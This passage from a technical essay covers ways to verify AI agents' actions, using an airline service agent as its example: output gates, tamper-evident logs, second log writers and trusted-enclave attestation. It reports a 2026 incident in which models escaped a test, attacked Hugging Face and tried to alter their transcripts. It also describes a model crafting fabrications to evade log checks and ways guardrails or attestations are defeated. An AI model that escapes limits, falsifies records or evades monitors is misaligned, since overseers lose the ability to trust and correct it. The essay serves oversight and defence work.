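A gate helps most when a product takes actions, because the harm comes from a call that code can stop. It helps less with a chatbot that only answers questions, as Air Canada's did, because the harm happens when someone believes a wrong answer. Agents that take actions can also do harm through their answers. The few attacks that still achieved their goal against FORGE used the agent's final reply, which the gate did not check.

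An operator can also put a gate in front of the reply, but only for properties of the text that code can check. Format is the simplest of these. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) gives the example of checking that output is valid JSON, a standard data format, and has the required fields, while tone and harmfulness need a model to judge them. Format checks prevent failures in the software that reads the output next, but a well-formed answer can still be completely wrong.

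Links are more useful to check. One rule in *NOMOS* blocks a message if it contains a web address that the user never mentioned. The rule can stop an agent from leaking data through a link, as in the EchoLeak attack, without interpreting the message. It would also block helpful links, so an airline might instead allow only addresses on its own website.

Code can confirm that a cited page exists and contains the quoted words, but not that the page supports the conclusion. It can also compare each amount in a reply with the fare or refund in the database. It is safer still for code to write the sentence stating the amount, so that "we have refunded 400 dollars" appears only after the payment system has confirmed the refund. That way, an agent cannot announce a refund that the gate has just blocked.

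None of these checks would necessarily have caught the mistake in the Air Canada case, because the chatbot's link was genuine. To prevent that mistake, the airline would have needed a judge to compare the answer with the page, or a chatbot that quoted the policy instead of paraphrasing it.

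## What signed logs prove and what they leave out

If a customer disputes a cancellation months after the conversation, the airline needs evidence of what its agent did. A signed log can provide that evidence. It protects well against later changes to the record, but it is little help if the action was never recorded.

### Building the log

Suppose the agent's software writes three entries about one conversation:

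- e₁: at 10:02, the agent read the reservation
- e₂: at 10:03, the customer asked what a cancellation would cost
- e₃: at 10:04, the agent cancelled the reservation and refunded 400 dollars

The customer had only asked a question. A replacement ticket now costs 700 dollars, and the customer wants the airline to pay the difference. The airline would be better off if e₂ read "the customer confirmed the cancellation".

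A hash chain can reveal that edit. With a fixed starting value h₀, the three digests are:

h₁ = H(e₁, h₀)
h₂ = H(e₂, h₁)
h₃ = H(e₃, h₂)

If someone changes, removes or moves e₂ and nothing else, the stored digests no longer match. But a forger can still recompute h₂ and h₃, or cut off e₃ and leave a valid chain of two entries.

If the software also signs h₃, a forger needs the airline's private key too. An intruder who takes over the logging machine may get that key. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that needs little computation and prevents such an intruder from reading entries written before the break-in, or altering or destroying them undetected. To protect old entries from changes, the machine can replace the secret key with a hash of itself after every entry and erase the old key. An intruder who finds the current key then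 cannot work back to earlier ones. Entries written after the break-in remain untrustworthy, and an operator that kept a copy of the first key can still forge everything.

The airline may also need to show the customer e₂ without revealing other passengers' entries. A Merkle tree makes this possible. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the digests in pairs until a single digest, the root, remains. With three entries, it uses the last one twice:

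a = H(H(e₁), H(e₂))
b = H(H(e₃), H(e₃))
M = H(a, b)

To prove that e₂ is in the log, the airline gives the customer e₂, H(e₁) and b. The customer hashes e₂, combines the result with H(e₁) to get a, combines a with b, and compares the outcome with the root M. Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof, so 20 digests are enough for about a million entries. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed in 2009 how to build efficient tamper-evident logs from such trees.

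Finally, the airline can give another party a checkpoint, which is a digest of the log so far. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, divide the log into batches, typically of 100 entries, and compute for each batch t

Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

where Mₜ is the root of that batch's tree. Each R depends on the one before, so a single 32-byte value commits the airline to everything it has logged up to that point.

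### Who can still rewrite the log

If nobody else has a checkpoint, an employee with the key can change e₂, recompute every digest that depends on it and sign the result. Every check then succeeds, because the airline would have produced the same log if the customer had really agreed. Anyone who holds an earlier R can show that the log has changed.

A checkpoint protects only the entries it covers, and only after it leaves the airline. If the airline logs one entry per second in batches of 100, it has up to 100 seconds in which it could edit an entry undetected.

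| Tampering | Does the hash chain reveal it? | Do the chain and signature reveal it? | Does an outside checkpoint reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider edits e₂ but not the digests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An outsider edits e₂ and recomputes the digests | No | Yes | Yes |
| The airline edits e₂, recomputes the digests and signs again | No | No | Yes |
| The airline shows two people different logs | No | No | Yes, if both use the same checkpoint |
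| The software never records e₃ | No | No | No |

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their system by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It did not detect changes to the final entry, because each entry carries the digest of the one before it and no later entry covers the last. Adding the Merkle tree fixed this, but only the checkpoint detected a second, conflicting version of the log. These results follow almost directly from the design, so they mainly confirm that the software works. The simulated attacker also left the later digests unchanged, but a real one could recompute them.

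Who should hold the checkpoint depends on who might disagree. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage enough for internal audits. Two companies that have agreed on an auditor can use a timestamping service or a public log. A public blockchain is worth its extra complexity mainly when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust.

More simply, the airline could put the latest checkpoint in each customer's confirmation email. Few customers would check it, but the airline could not know who had kept the email, so rewriting the log would be risky.

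### What the log costs

With all layers switched on, Bindschaedler and colleagues' system took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes per entry, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one entry in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds, because the software then closed a batch and prepared the checkpoint. The tests used simulated agent activity on a single computer, but even a much slower system would add little time to a conversation in which one call to a judge model takes a second or more. Ten million entries with all layers on would fill about 5 gigabytes.

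Publishing the checkpoints for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee blockchain network, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself, at the fees the researchers assumed. For comparison, 100,000 verdicts from a judge model at 1.4 cents each would cost $1,400.

The larger burden is probably looking after the keys and the full entries. If the airline loses the entries and keeps only the digests, it can prove that a log existed but not what it contained. The full entries contain passenger details, so Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key. An auditor who investigates three refunds then receives three keys and cannot read the other entries.

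The design of the entries also matters. Each entry in this system has separate fields for the proposed action, the gate's decision, any human approval, what ran and what changed, along with the data and software versions involved. In a simulated incident, a text search of a plain log for the relevant rule check returned 79 matches, of which one was correct. A search of the structured field returned only that one.

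### Why an intact log can be incomplete

All these layers protect the log's integrity but cannot show that it is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. If an action bypasses their recorder, the log contains no sign of it and every check still passes.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that better cryptography on the agent's own log cannot solve this problem. An auditor might check the claim that every refund in March followed the rules, using a decision rule that returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

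Suppose the log contains two valid refunds, a and b. These may be the only refunds the agent paid, in which case the claim is true. But the agent may also have paid a third refund, c, which broke the rules and which its software never logged. The log's entries, digests, signatures and checkpoints are the same in both cases, so a decision rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict. "Supported" and "contradicted" would each be wrong in one of the two cases, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

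This reasoning applies to every log without a visible violation, so no sound rule that uses only the audited party's records can confirm compliance. Remedies such as stronger signatures or more frequent checkpoints therefore don't solve the problem.

The proof assumes that the agent's software can leave a forbidden action out of its log without changing anyone else's records. That assumption fails if, for example, a gate outside the agent's control must both approve and record every refund.

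Showing that a violation occurred is easier than showing that none did, because one authentic example can be enough. But if the violation is a missing approval, the record that should contain the approval must be complete.

### Three emails in the log, four at the gateway

The same paper applies its method to an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". To make this checkable, the auditor narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. A signed-in person must have approved each email's recipient and attachment before it was sent. The relevant records are the agent's log, the log of the server that issues approvals, and the log of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through.

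The agent's log, which has valid signatures and an intact chain, contains three such emails, but the gateway's log contains four. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route that its software does not log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The approval server has no record matching the extra email, but this does not prove a violation by the agent, because nobody knows who sent it. The paper therefore calls the email undecidable and recommends that the gateway record which program sends each message.

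Another email in the example does contradict the firm's claim. The policy requires an approval from the server, but the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains none. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the agent's own software wrote it.

An airline has the same difficulty with customers' consent. If its agent's software is the only source for the log entry "the customer confirmed", signing the entry does not prove that the customer agreed.

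### Testing an outside log

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a second record helps. The researchers added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding agent, and then made aider's software write false records. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain flagged none of the 28 falsehoods, because the software had computed the hashes from the false records. A log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28.

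The second writer records all traffic between the software and the model, every program the software starts and every file it changes. Ordinary code then compares this outside log with the agent's record. Entries found only in the outside log were omitted from the agent's record, and entries found only in the agent's record were fabricated or altered.

The researchers knew what was false in those 28 runs, so they also ran harder tests. In one, they fixed the comparison rules before collecting records from 84 new runs, then altered copies of some records. The comparison found 64 of the 66 alterations. The check for fabrications flagged none of the 84 original records.

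In an earlier test, with records in five formats, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. False alarms fell to one after the researchers exempted more kinds of text that the software legitimately adds, but they had already seen the records when they made this change. An operator should therefore expect some false alarms until it has adapted the rules to its own software.

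The researchers also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add fabrications that would pass them. None of its 65 attempts with new text succeeded, but all 35 attempts that reused a sentence from the record succeeded. A one-line fix that lets each recorded sentence count only once stopped every attempt in a second round of 50.

Some records also had omissions even though nobody had tampered with them. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the coding agent SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. This fault or a similar one affected 19 of its 28 runs with one model, and the resulting records looked complete. Of the 365 unaltered records, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

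Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second record. One model flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the unaltered ones. Human readers, deciding by majority among three, flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the unaltered ones.

Dai and colleagues also had a language model inspect the source code of 16 agent frameworks (software packages for building agents). None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the agent's own software. A check with a second model gave the same result. An airline that builds on such a framework will probably have to add a second log writer itself.

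These experiments covered five coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not apply to customer service. The hash chain result still applies there because it follows from how a hash chain works.

### Choosing a second writer for the airline

The airline already deals with systems that record its agent's actions for their own purposes:

| Action | Possible second writer | Outside the airline's control? |
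|---|---|---|
| Paying a refund | Payment company | Yes |
| Cancelling a booking | Booking system | Only if another company runs it |
| Emailing a customer | Mail gateway, or the customer's mailbox | The mailbox is, the gateway may not be |
| Making a promise in the chat | Model provider, or the customer's own copy | Yes |

The airline can check refunds by comparing its log with the payment company's record every night. A payment that is missing from the log suggests an omission, while a logged refund without a payment suggests a false entry or a failed transfer. To be matched, both records need a shared reference number, the amount and the destination. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* criticises a draft internet standard on agent identity for requiring logs to record the requested action but not details such as the recipient.

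The second writer should be close to where the action takes effect. Dai and colleagues used agent software that changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the agent's record received it, so the log of model traffic also contained the false pass. A separate record of how the test program had ended revealed the change in all 11 runs with a failed test. The airline's software might likewise tell the model that a refund had succeeded when the payment company had rejected it. The model provider's copy of the conversation would repeat the error, but the payment company's record would show the rejection.

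How independent the second writer must be depends on the threat. A mail gateway run by another department of the airline can reveal a fault in the agent's software, but its log is weaker evidence for a customer who suspects the airline itself. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) makes the general point that if the operator controls the log, others still have to trust the operator, even if the log can reveal tampering.

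The model provider's records may be useful evidence in such a dispute. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls and found that every one matched their outside log exactly. The airline could use such copies to show what its software passed to the model as the customer's words, but they can't show that the software passed those words on accurately. The airline would also need a provider that stores conversations, which may conflict with its privacy commitments.

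A log also needs protection from the agents whose actions it records. Brömme recounts a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped the limits of an internal cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that agents had tried to fake, edit or delete parts of their transcripts. An outside checkpoint could have made later edits detectable, but it could not have revealed messages that were never recorded.

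### What EU law requires

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must let people identify risks, follow the system after release and monitor its operation. The article sets more specific minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include details such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result.

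The article does not mention signatures, hash chains, outside checkpoints or a second writer. An ordinary log that only the operator controls might therefore satisfy it, even though an outsider could not use that log to confirm that the agent had followed its rules.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, changed when Article 12 starts to apply. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as toys. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

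The airline's service agent is probably not a high-risk system, because Annex III does not include ordinary customer service. An office agent that ranks job applicants would much more clearly be high-risk. For most airlines, the practical reason to keep a good log is therefore to prepare for refund disputes rather than to comply with Article 12.

### Signatures that must last for years

A log may be needed as evidence long after the airline signs it. If someone learns to forge the airline's signatures in 2030, a customer could produce a fake entry dated 2026, and the airline could dismiss a genuine entry as fake. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make this more pressing, although their statement describes no immediate threat to the public. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of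 several years from now.

Three days before that announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of national security systems to list the public-key algorithms they use, and stressed the importance of being able to replace them (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Public-key algorithms include digital signatures but not hash functions, which is some evidence that the chains and trees in a log are safe. The statement by Anthropic and OpenAI also exempts NIST's post-quantum standards, one of which, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, is built from hash functions. This is further evidence, but it is indirect, because SLH-DSA could survive some weaknesses in a hash function that would damage a log.

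SLH-DSA may also be a better choice for long-lived logs than ML-DSA, the other post-quantum signature scheme. Otto reports that Anthropic published separate results that same week, which weaken the mathematics behind ML-DSA. Anthropic described no practical break but said it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. SLH-DSA's signatures are much larger, but this matters little if the airline signs only one checkpoint per batch.

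An airline with an existing log can sign the latest checkpoint with a new scheme instead of signing every old entry again, because that checkpoint depends on all earlier entries. If the airline gives the signed checkpoint to an outside party, that party can later confirm that the old entries and their signatures existed by the date it received the checkpoint. The airline has to do this before forgery becomes practical, because nobody could use a later checkpoint to tell old signatures from recent forgeries. The same concern applies to the keys that sign attestations for trusted enclaves.

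## What trusted enclaves prove, what they cost and how they fail

A customer who reads the airline's signed log cannot tell which software wrote it. The airline might publish a policy gate and then run a version with half the rules switched off. The airline must in turn trust its host, which can read passenger records in an ordinary machine's memory. Trusted enclaves address both problems by letting the customer and the airline rely on the chip instead of the company that runs it.

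### From loading to the outsider's check

Suppose the airline rents a machine from a cloud company and puts its gate, along with the software that runs the agent, in an enclave. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains the main steps.

When the software loads, the processor encrypts everything it sends to the memory chips. It generates the encryption key and stores it where no software can read it. The host's hypervisor, the program that divides a machine among customers, still assigns memory and disk space but can read only encrypted data. Early enclaves such as Intel's SGX protected a single application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, so the airline could move its existing software into one with few changes.

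The hardware also measures the software as it loads. A virtual machine starts in stages, such as firmware, operating system and application. If pᵢ is the code for stage i, the hardware updates a running digest:

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁, H(pᵢ))

This works like the hash chain in a log. The final value, m, is called the measurement. Changing one line of the gate's code changes m.

To prove something to an outsider, the program requests an attestation. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use one that contains the measurement m and a second digest,

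d = H(x, r)

where x is the customer's message and r is the reply. The platform signs m and d with a protected key, and a chain of certificates links that key to the chip maker or the cloud company.

A customer who receives the reply "your ticket cannot be cancelled" can then make three checks:

- The signature and certificates are valid under the platform's published key.
- The measurement matches the one computed from the gate's published code.
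- The digest d matches the message and reply that the customer has.

If all three succeed, the published program produced that reply to that message. For a live connection, the outsider should also send a random number and require it in the attestation, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. The attestation also lists firmware versions, so the outsider can reject a machine with known flaws.

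The airline can use the same procedure to protect its passenger records, by keeping them encrypted and releasing the key only after the enclave has passed the check. Otherwise the host could start a different program and receive the records before anyone noticed.

### Two guarantees and whom they depend on

An enclave guarantees secrecy from the host and proof of which program ran, but it does not guarantee that the program keeps running. According to Google's review of Intel TDX, availability is not one of TDX's security objectives, because the host can refuse to provide resources.

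An enclave keeps data secret only while the data is inside it. If the airline's agent calls Claude over the internet, Anthropic receives the conversation even though the cloud company cannot read it. The cloud company may still learn something from the timing and volume of traffic, or from which parts of memory the program uses.

Both guarantees require trust in the chip maker. Gloria Z points out that whoever can certify a chip's key could produce valid attestations for any program without having the chip. Outsiders also mostly cannot inspect how these chips are designed and manufactured, so a customer cannot check whether the maker built them correctly.

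Some enclaves also require trust in the cloud company. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves rely on Amazon's hypervisor to isolate and measure the program, and Jin and colleagues list this among their assumptions. An airline on Amazon's cloud would therefore still have to trust Amazon, but it would depend on one carefully built component instead of everyone with administrator access.

The third thing an outsider has to trust is the program itself. The attestation would still be valid if the program had a bug or was written to send passenger records to another server. An outsider has to read the source code, or rely on someone who has, and confirm that it produces the measured program. Confirming this can be difficult because compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different results.

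The measurement must also cover everything that affects the program's behaviour. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised gaps in measurement when it audited WhatsApp's enclave system. If the airline's gate read the 24-hour cancellation limit from a settings file outside the measured code, the airline could change the limit to zero, refuse every such cancellation, and still present an attestation for the published gate.

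### Proving that a guardrail ran

Many operators screen an agent's messages with a guardrail, often a small model that acts as a judge. Users normally have to trust the operator's claim that the guardrail is on. Jin and colleagues built a system that lets users verify that it is on without seeing the operator's private instructions to its agent.

The measured program consists of a public guardrail and a public wrapper around it. The operator's agent loads afterwards as a secret input, so it does not affect the measurement. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail, along with any tool calls the guardrail covers, and can attach a new attestation to each reply.

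The researchers tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The agent used GPT-5.1 through an external API. The two guardrails were Llama Guard 3, which classified content as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which picked out factual claims and checked them by searching the web.

To test the verification, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 runs, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the agent's reply in another 100. The check detected all 210 changes. Like the tampering tests on signed logs, this mainly confirms that the software works. None of the simulated attacks targeted the enclave hardware.

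The enclave made the guardrails and the agent's replies 25 to 38 percent slower. On one dataset, the average time to generate a reply rose from 2.1 to 2.8 seconds. Times varied a lot from request to request, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Creating an attestation took another 0.1 seconds, and verifying one took about 5 milliseconds.

The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour, at $0.192 instead of $0.0104, because the enclave had to hold all its software in memory and needed a larger machine. The difference is only about $130 a month, and the ratio would be much smaller for an airline that already rented a larger machine. The price excludes the cost of running a model in an enclave, since GPT-5.1 ran elsewhere.

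### Why this is not proof of safety

Llama Guard found 54 percent of the unsafe content in the test, and 41 percent of the items it flagged were harmless. Loki missed 19 percent of the non-factual answers and rejected 39 percent of the factual ones. A reply that the guardrail wrongly passes gets the same valid attestation as a harmless one, so a user who treats the attestation as proof of safety may be worse off than a user with no attestation.

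Users can verify a guardrail only if its code is public, so a dishonest operator can study the code and adjust the agent until harmful replies get through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a valid proof.

If the wrapper lets the agent run commands, the agent might also disable the guardrail from inside the enclave after the hardware has measured it. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only text instructions from the operator, not executable code.

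A policy gate is a better candidate for attestation than a guardrail model. A customer who can verify that the gate applied the airline's 14 published rules to a request also knows that the decision did not depend on a model's judgement of those rules. But the gate gets its facts from the booking database. If the database is outside the enclave, the airline could supply a false purchase date and get a valid attestation for a wrong decision.

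An attestation also covers only the program that produced it. Gloria Z notes that a host could run one virtual machine with the required monitoring and a second without it. Similarly, the airline could route most refunds through the attested gate and leave another route open for its staff. The payment company could close this gap by accepting refund requests only from a program that presents the right attestation. That would provide complete mediation, but it requires the payment company's cooperation.

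### Tying a served model to a safety test

An attested guardrail does not prove which model produced the reply. A provider might pass a safety test with one model and then serve a cheaper one. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use enclaves in *Attestable Audits* to link the tested model to the one serving the user.

The protocol has three steps. If the model is too large, the provider can first have an enclave compress it and attest that the smaller version came from the original. For the audit, the provider loads the encrypted model into an enclave and the auditor loads the encrypted test. Neither can see what the other loaded, which keeps the provider from training on the test questions and the auditor from copying the model. The enclave then runs the test and publishes the score, with an attestation that contains hashes of the model and the test.

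In the last step, when someone uses the model, a new enclave checks that its model has the same hash as the audited one and stops if it does not. Each answer then comes with an attestation that links the model, the test score, the user's prompt and the answer. A user could later show the attestation to a regulator as evidence that the test had missed a problem.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which forced it to use ordinary processors instead of GPUs. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80. The same model cost $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and an uncompressed version cost $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, while running without a GPU raised it roughly twentyfold. The prototype would also be far too slow for live chat, since it generated 1.84 tokens per second, against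 202 on the GPU.

As with the guardrail, the value of the attestation depends on what it attests to. In one of the tests, the compressed model gave toxic answers in 2.4 percent of cases, and a user could verify that score. But an airline couldn't use it to judge how well the model applies baggage rules. A test built from the airline's own past conversations would be more useful.

The protocol could also catch some honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version of a model. It would not necessarily have caught the faults that degraded Claude in 2025. If a compiler bug affects the program during both the audit and normal use, the hashes still match.

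Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the protocol on hardware from several makers, so that each outsider can choose which maker to trust. This makes the proof more robust but weakens secrecy, because a flaw in any one of those platforms could expose the model.

### What GPU enclaves cost

Large models need GPUs, and recent Nvidia GPUs have a confidential mode. An enclave on the main processor connects to the GPU over an encrypted link, and the GPU provides its own attestation. Published estimates of the overhead range from about 1 to 40 percent.

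*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that throughput, the amount of text generated per second, fell by 4 to 8 percent on an H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), by three Mozilla employees, reports a larger slowdown on the same type of GPU, with the average delay rising by 21 to 28 percent and the median by up to 30 percent. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) covers tests of the newer B200 done for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field.

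| Study | Setup | Throughput lost | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, 7-billion-parameter model | 4–8% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, two models, fixed rate of requests | 15–17% | 21–28% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | One to eight B200s | 1–3% | – |
| Asad and Grunseid, stock software | One B200 | 35–39% | – |

Part of the variation comes from how the figures are calculated. Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent in the test shown here, but they divide the difference by the confidential machine's lower throughput. Relative to the ordinary machine, as in the table, the losses are 15 and 17 percent. Throughput and delay are also different measures, so a 30 percent longer delay does not contradict an 8 percent loss of throughput.

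Software probably explains more. The main processor controls a GPU by sending it many small commands, and Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode raised the overhead of each command from about 3 to 16 microseconds. They then simulated one step of text generation, which took 181 commands. The step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode as in ordinary mode when the processor sent the commands one at a time, but only 4 percent longer when it sent them as one prepared batch. Confidential mode hardly affected the GPU's own calculations, so an operator whose software sends commands in prepared batches can avoid most of the slowdown.

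When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them causes a slowdown that is harder to avoid. In the tuned setups, performance fell by less than 1 percent on one GPU, about 1.5 percent on four and 3 percent on eight. It fell by 10 to 13 percent in training, which requires much more of this traffic.

The performance loss also depends on the machine's load. Chrapek and colleagues found that it shrank as the GPU handled larger batches and longer inputs, because the fixed overhead was spread over more work. In another test by Wang and colleagues, which held the number of requests in progress constant, the median delay generally rose by 9 to 16 percent. But the larger model reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with 40 in ordinary mode. Near that limit, a small loss of capacity can cause a long queue, so Wang and colleagues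 recommend starting with 15 to 25 percent spare capacity on a similar machine.

Confidential.ai has an interest in a low figure, but its result is more credible because its researchers compared both modes on the same machine and identified where the time went. They also report that an early run showed a 16 percent loss instead of the true 2 percent, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a bad state. An operator should treat a loss of 1 to 3 percent as achievable with careful tuning, and test its own software before assuming it will do as well.

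The figures are also for different levels of protection. Chrapek and colleagues note that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, while the generation that includes the B200 does. Neither Asad and Grunseid nor Wang and colleagues tested whether the protection works.

For the airline, a 30 percent increase would lengthen a two-second reply to 2.6 seconds, which most customers would tolerate. An airline that buys its model over the internet cannot switch on confidential mode itself, so it needs a provider that offers it. If it only wants to protect a small judge model, an enclave on an ordinary processor may be cheaper, because in tests by Chrapek and colleagues a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token for small workloads.

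### How TEE.fail forged attestations

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the enclaves of the main chip makers. The attack works because server processors always encrypt the same data in the same memory location to the same result. An attacker who watches the traffic between processor and memory can therefore recognise repeated values and sometimes work out a secret key from them.

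The researchers extracted the key that authenticates a fully updated Intel machine's attestations. They could then sign attestations for programs running outside any enclave, making unprotected programs look protected. They could also read protected data, so the attack broke both guarantees.

The researchers also used the attack to run unprotected programs while passing Nvidia's check, by presenting a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine.

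The attack requires control of the server's operating system and physical access to its memory. The equipment cost under $1,000, compared with earlier estimates of about $170,000. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes it as a three-minute attack. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

AMD and Intel did not treat the attack as a flaw they had to fix. AMD announced no plans for a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because SEV-SNP is not meant to stop physical attacks. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025) and listed three generations of affected server processors. Nvidia acknowledged the issue and was reportedly preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

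Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with a software update, so an update could not fix the underlying problem. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers used stronger encryption but protected at most 512 megabytes of memory, whereas the server version supports up to a terabyte. The makers gave up some protection to provide the capacity that cloud customers need. Programs can add their own countermeasures, but The Hacker News reports that these are likely to be expensive.

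### Attacks and fixes in 2026

Researchers published at least six more attacks on enclaves in 2026. Most require no physical access:

| Attack | Published | Affected | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | January | AMD | Control of the host's software | Run code inside a protected machine |
| Fabricked | April | AMD | Control of the host's software | Read and change memory, forge attestations |
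| TDXRay | April | Intel | Control of the host's software | Infer some data from memory use |
| DDRop | September | Intel and AMD | The same, plus brief physical access | On Intel, read memory in the default mode and forge attestations |
| Mior | November | AMD | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | Read and change memory, forge attestations |
| Skyfall | November | AMD | Control of the hypervisor | Read data |

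Software-only attacks are a serious problem for the claim that enclaves keep data secret from the host, because the host controls its own software. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked worked every time. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a related way to leave AMD's memory protections uninitialised while the secure processor's own startup checks still pass. In another attack, Staleus, XCA gained read and write access inside a virtual machine that had passed attestation.

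Chip makers can fix many of these software flaws. AMD rated StackWarp low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for its server processors had been available since July 2025, six months before the researchers published. For Mior and Skyfall, AMD lists fixes dated 12 August 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*. But AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior, and hosts then have to install it, so some machines are probably still exposed.

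Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) leaves the remedy to the developers of the protected software. The attack exploits programs whose memory access patterns depend on secret data, and Intel advises developers to avoid such patterns. An airline would find it difficult to check for them in software it did not write.

Like TEE.fail, the attack in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) needs physical access, but it interferes with memory instead of only observing it. The researchers built the attack device from parts worth $159. The attack works because these processors can't tell whether encrypted data in memory is current. By making a machine keep using old data, the researchers took control of protections on a fully updated Intel system.

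Some of their results depend on Intel's settings. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that an attacker could read another customer's memory only in TDX's default mode. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that an attacker could still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine in the stronger, optional mode. The stronger mode therefore gives some protection to an operator that wants secrecy, but it does not protect an outsider who relies on the attestation from this forgery.

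Another weakness is in the connection to the enclave. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker can redirect a client's encrypted data to a compromised machine even though the client has verified a genuine enclave. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects products in use, including the enclave system behind WhatsApp's AI features.

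The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 could affect attestations too. Intel plans to add post-quantum cryptography as it phases out SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. This helps only with future hardware, and the keys in a chip are harder to replace than the key an operator uses to sign its own log.

### How much the need for physical access helps

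Schneier dismisses the makers' defence that TEE.fail requires physical access: "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". A cloud company has physical access to its own machines, and an enclave is supposed to protect data even from that company.

Defenders reply that enclaves were never meant to stop every physical attack. Rob Stubbs, commenting on Schneier's post, argues that their main benefits are protection from malicious code on the same machine and proof of which code is running. Physical attacks require access to the machine, which excludes nearly everyone who attacks over the internet. Large data centres also have cameras and locked cages. The remaining attackers listed by De Meulemeester and colleagues include rogue technicians, people who tamper with hardware during delivery, and authorities that can compel access.

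This reply is fairly convincing when the airline wants to keep passenger records secret from individual employees of a large cloud company. An intruder would need to reach the particular machine that holds the records, probably on camera. The company could still order such an attack itself, but it would risk its whole cloud business for one airline's data.

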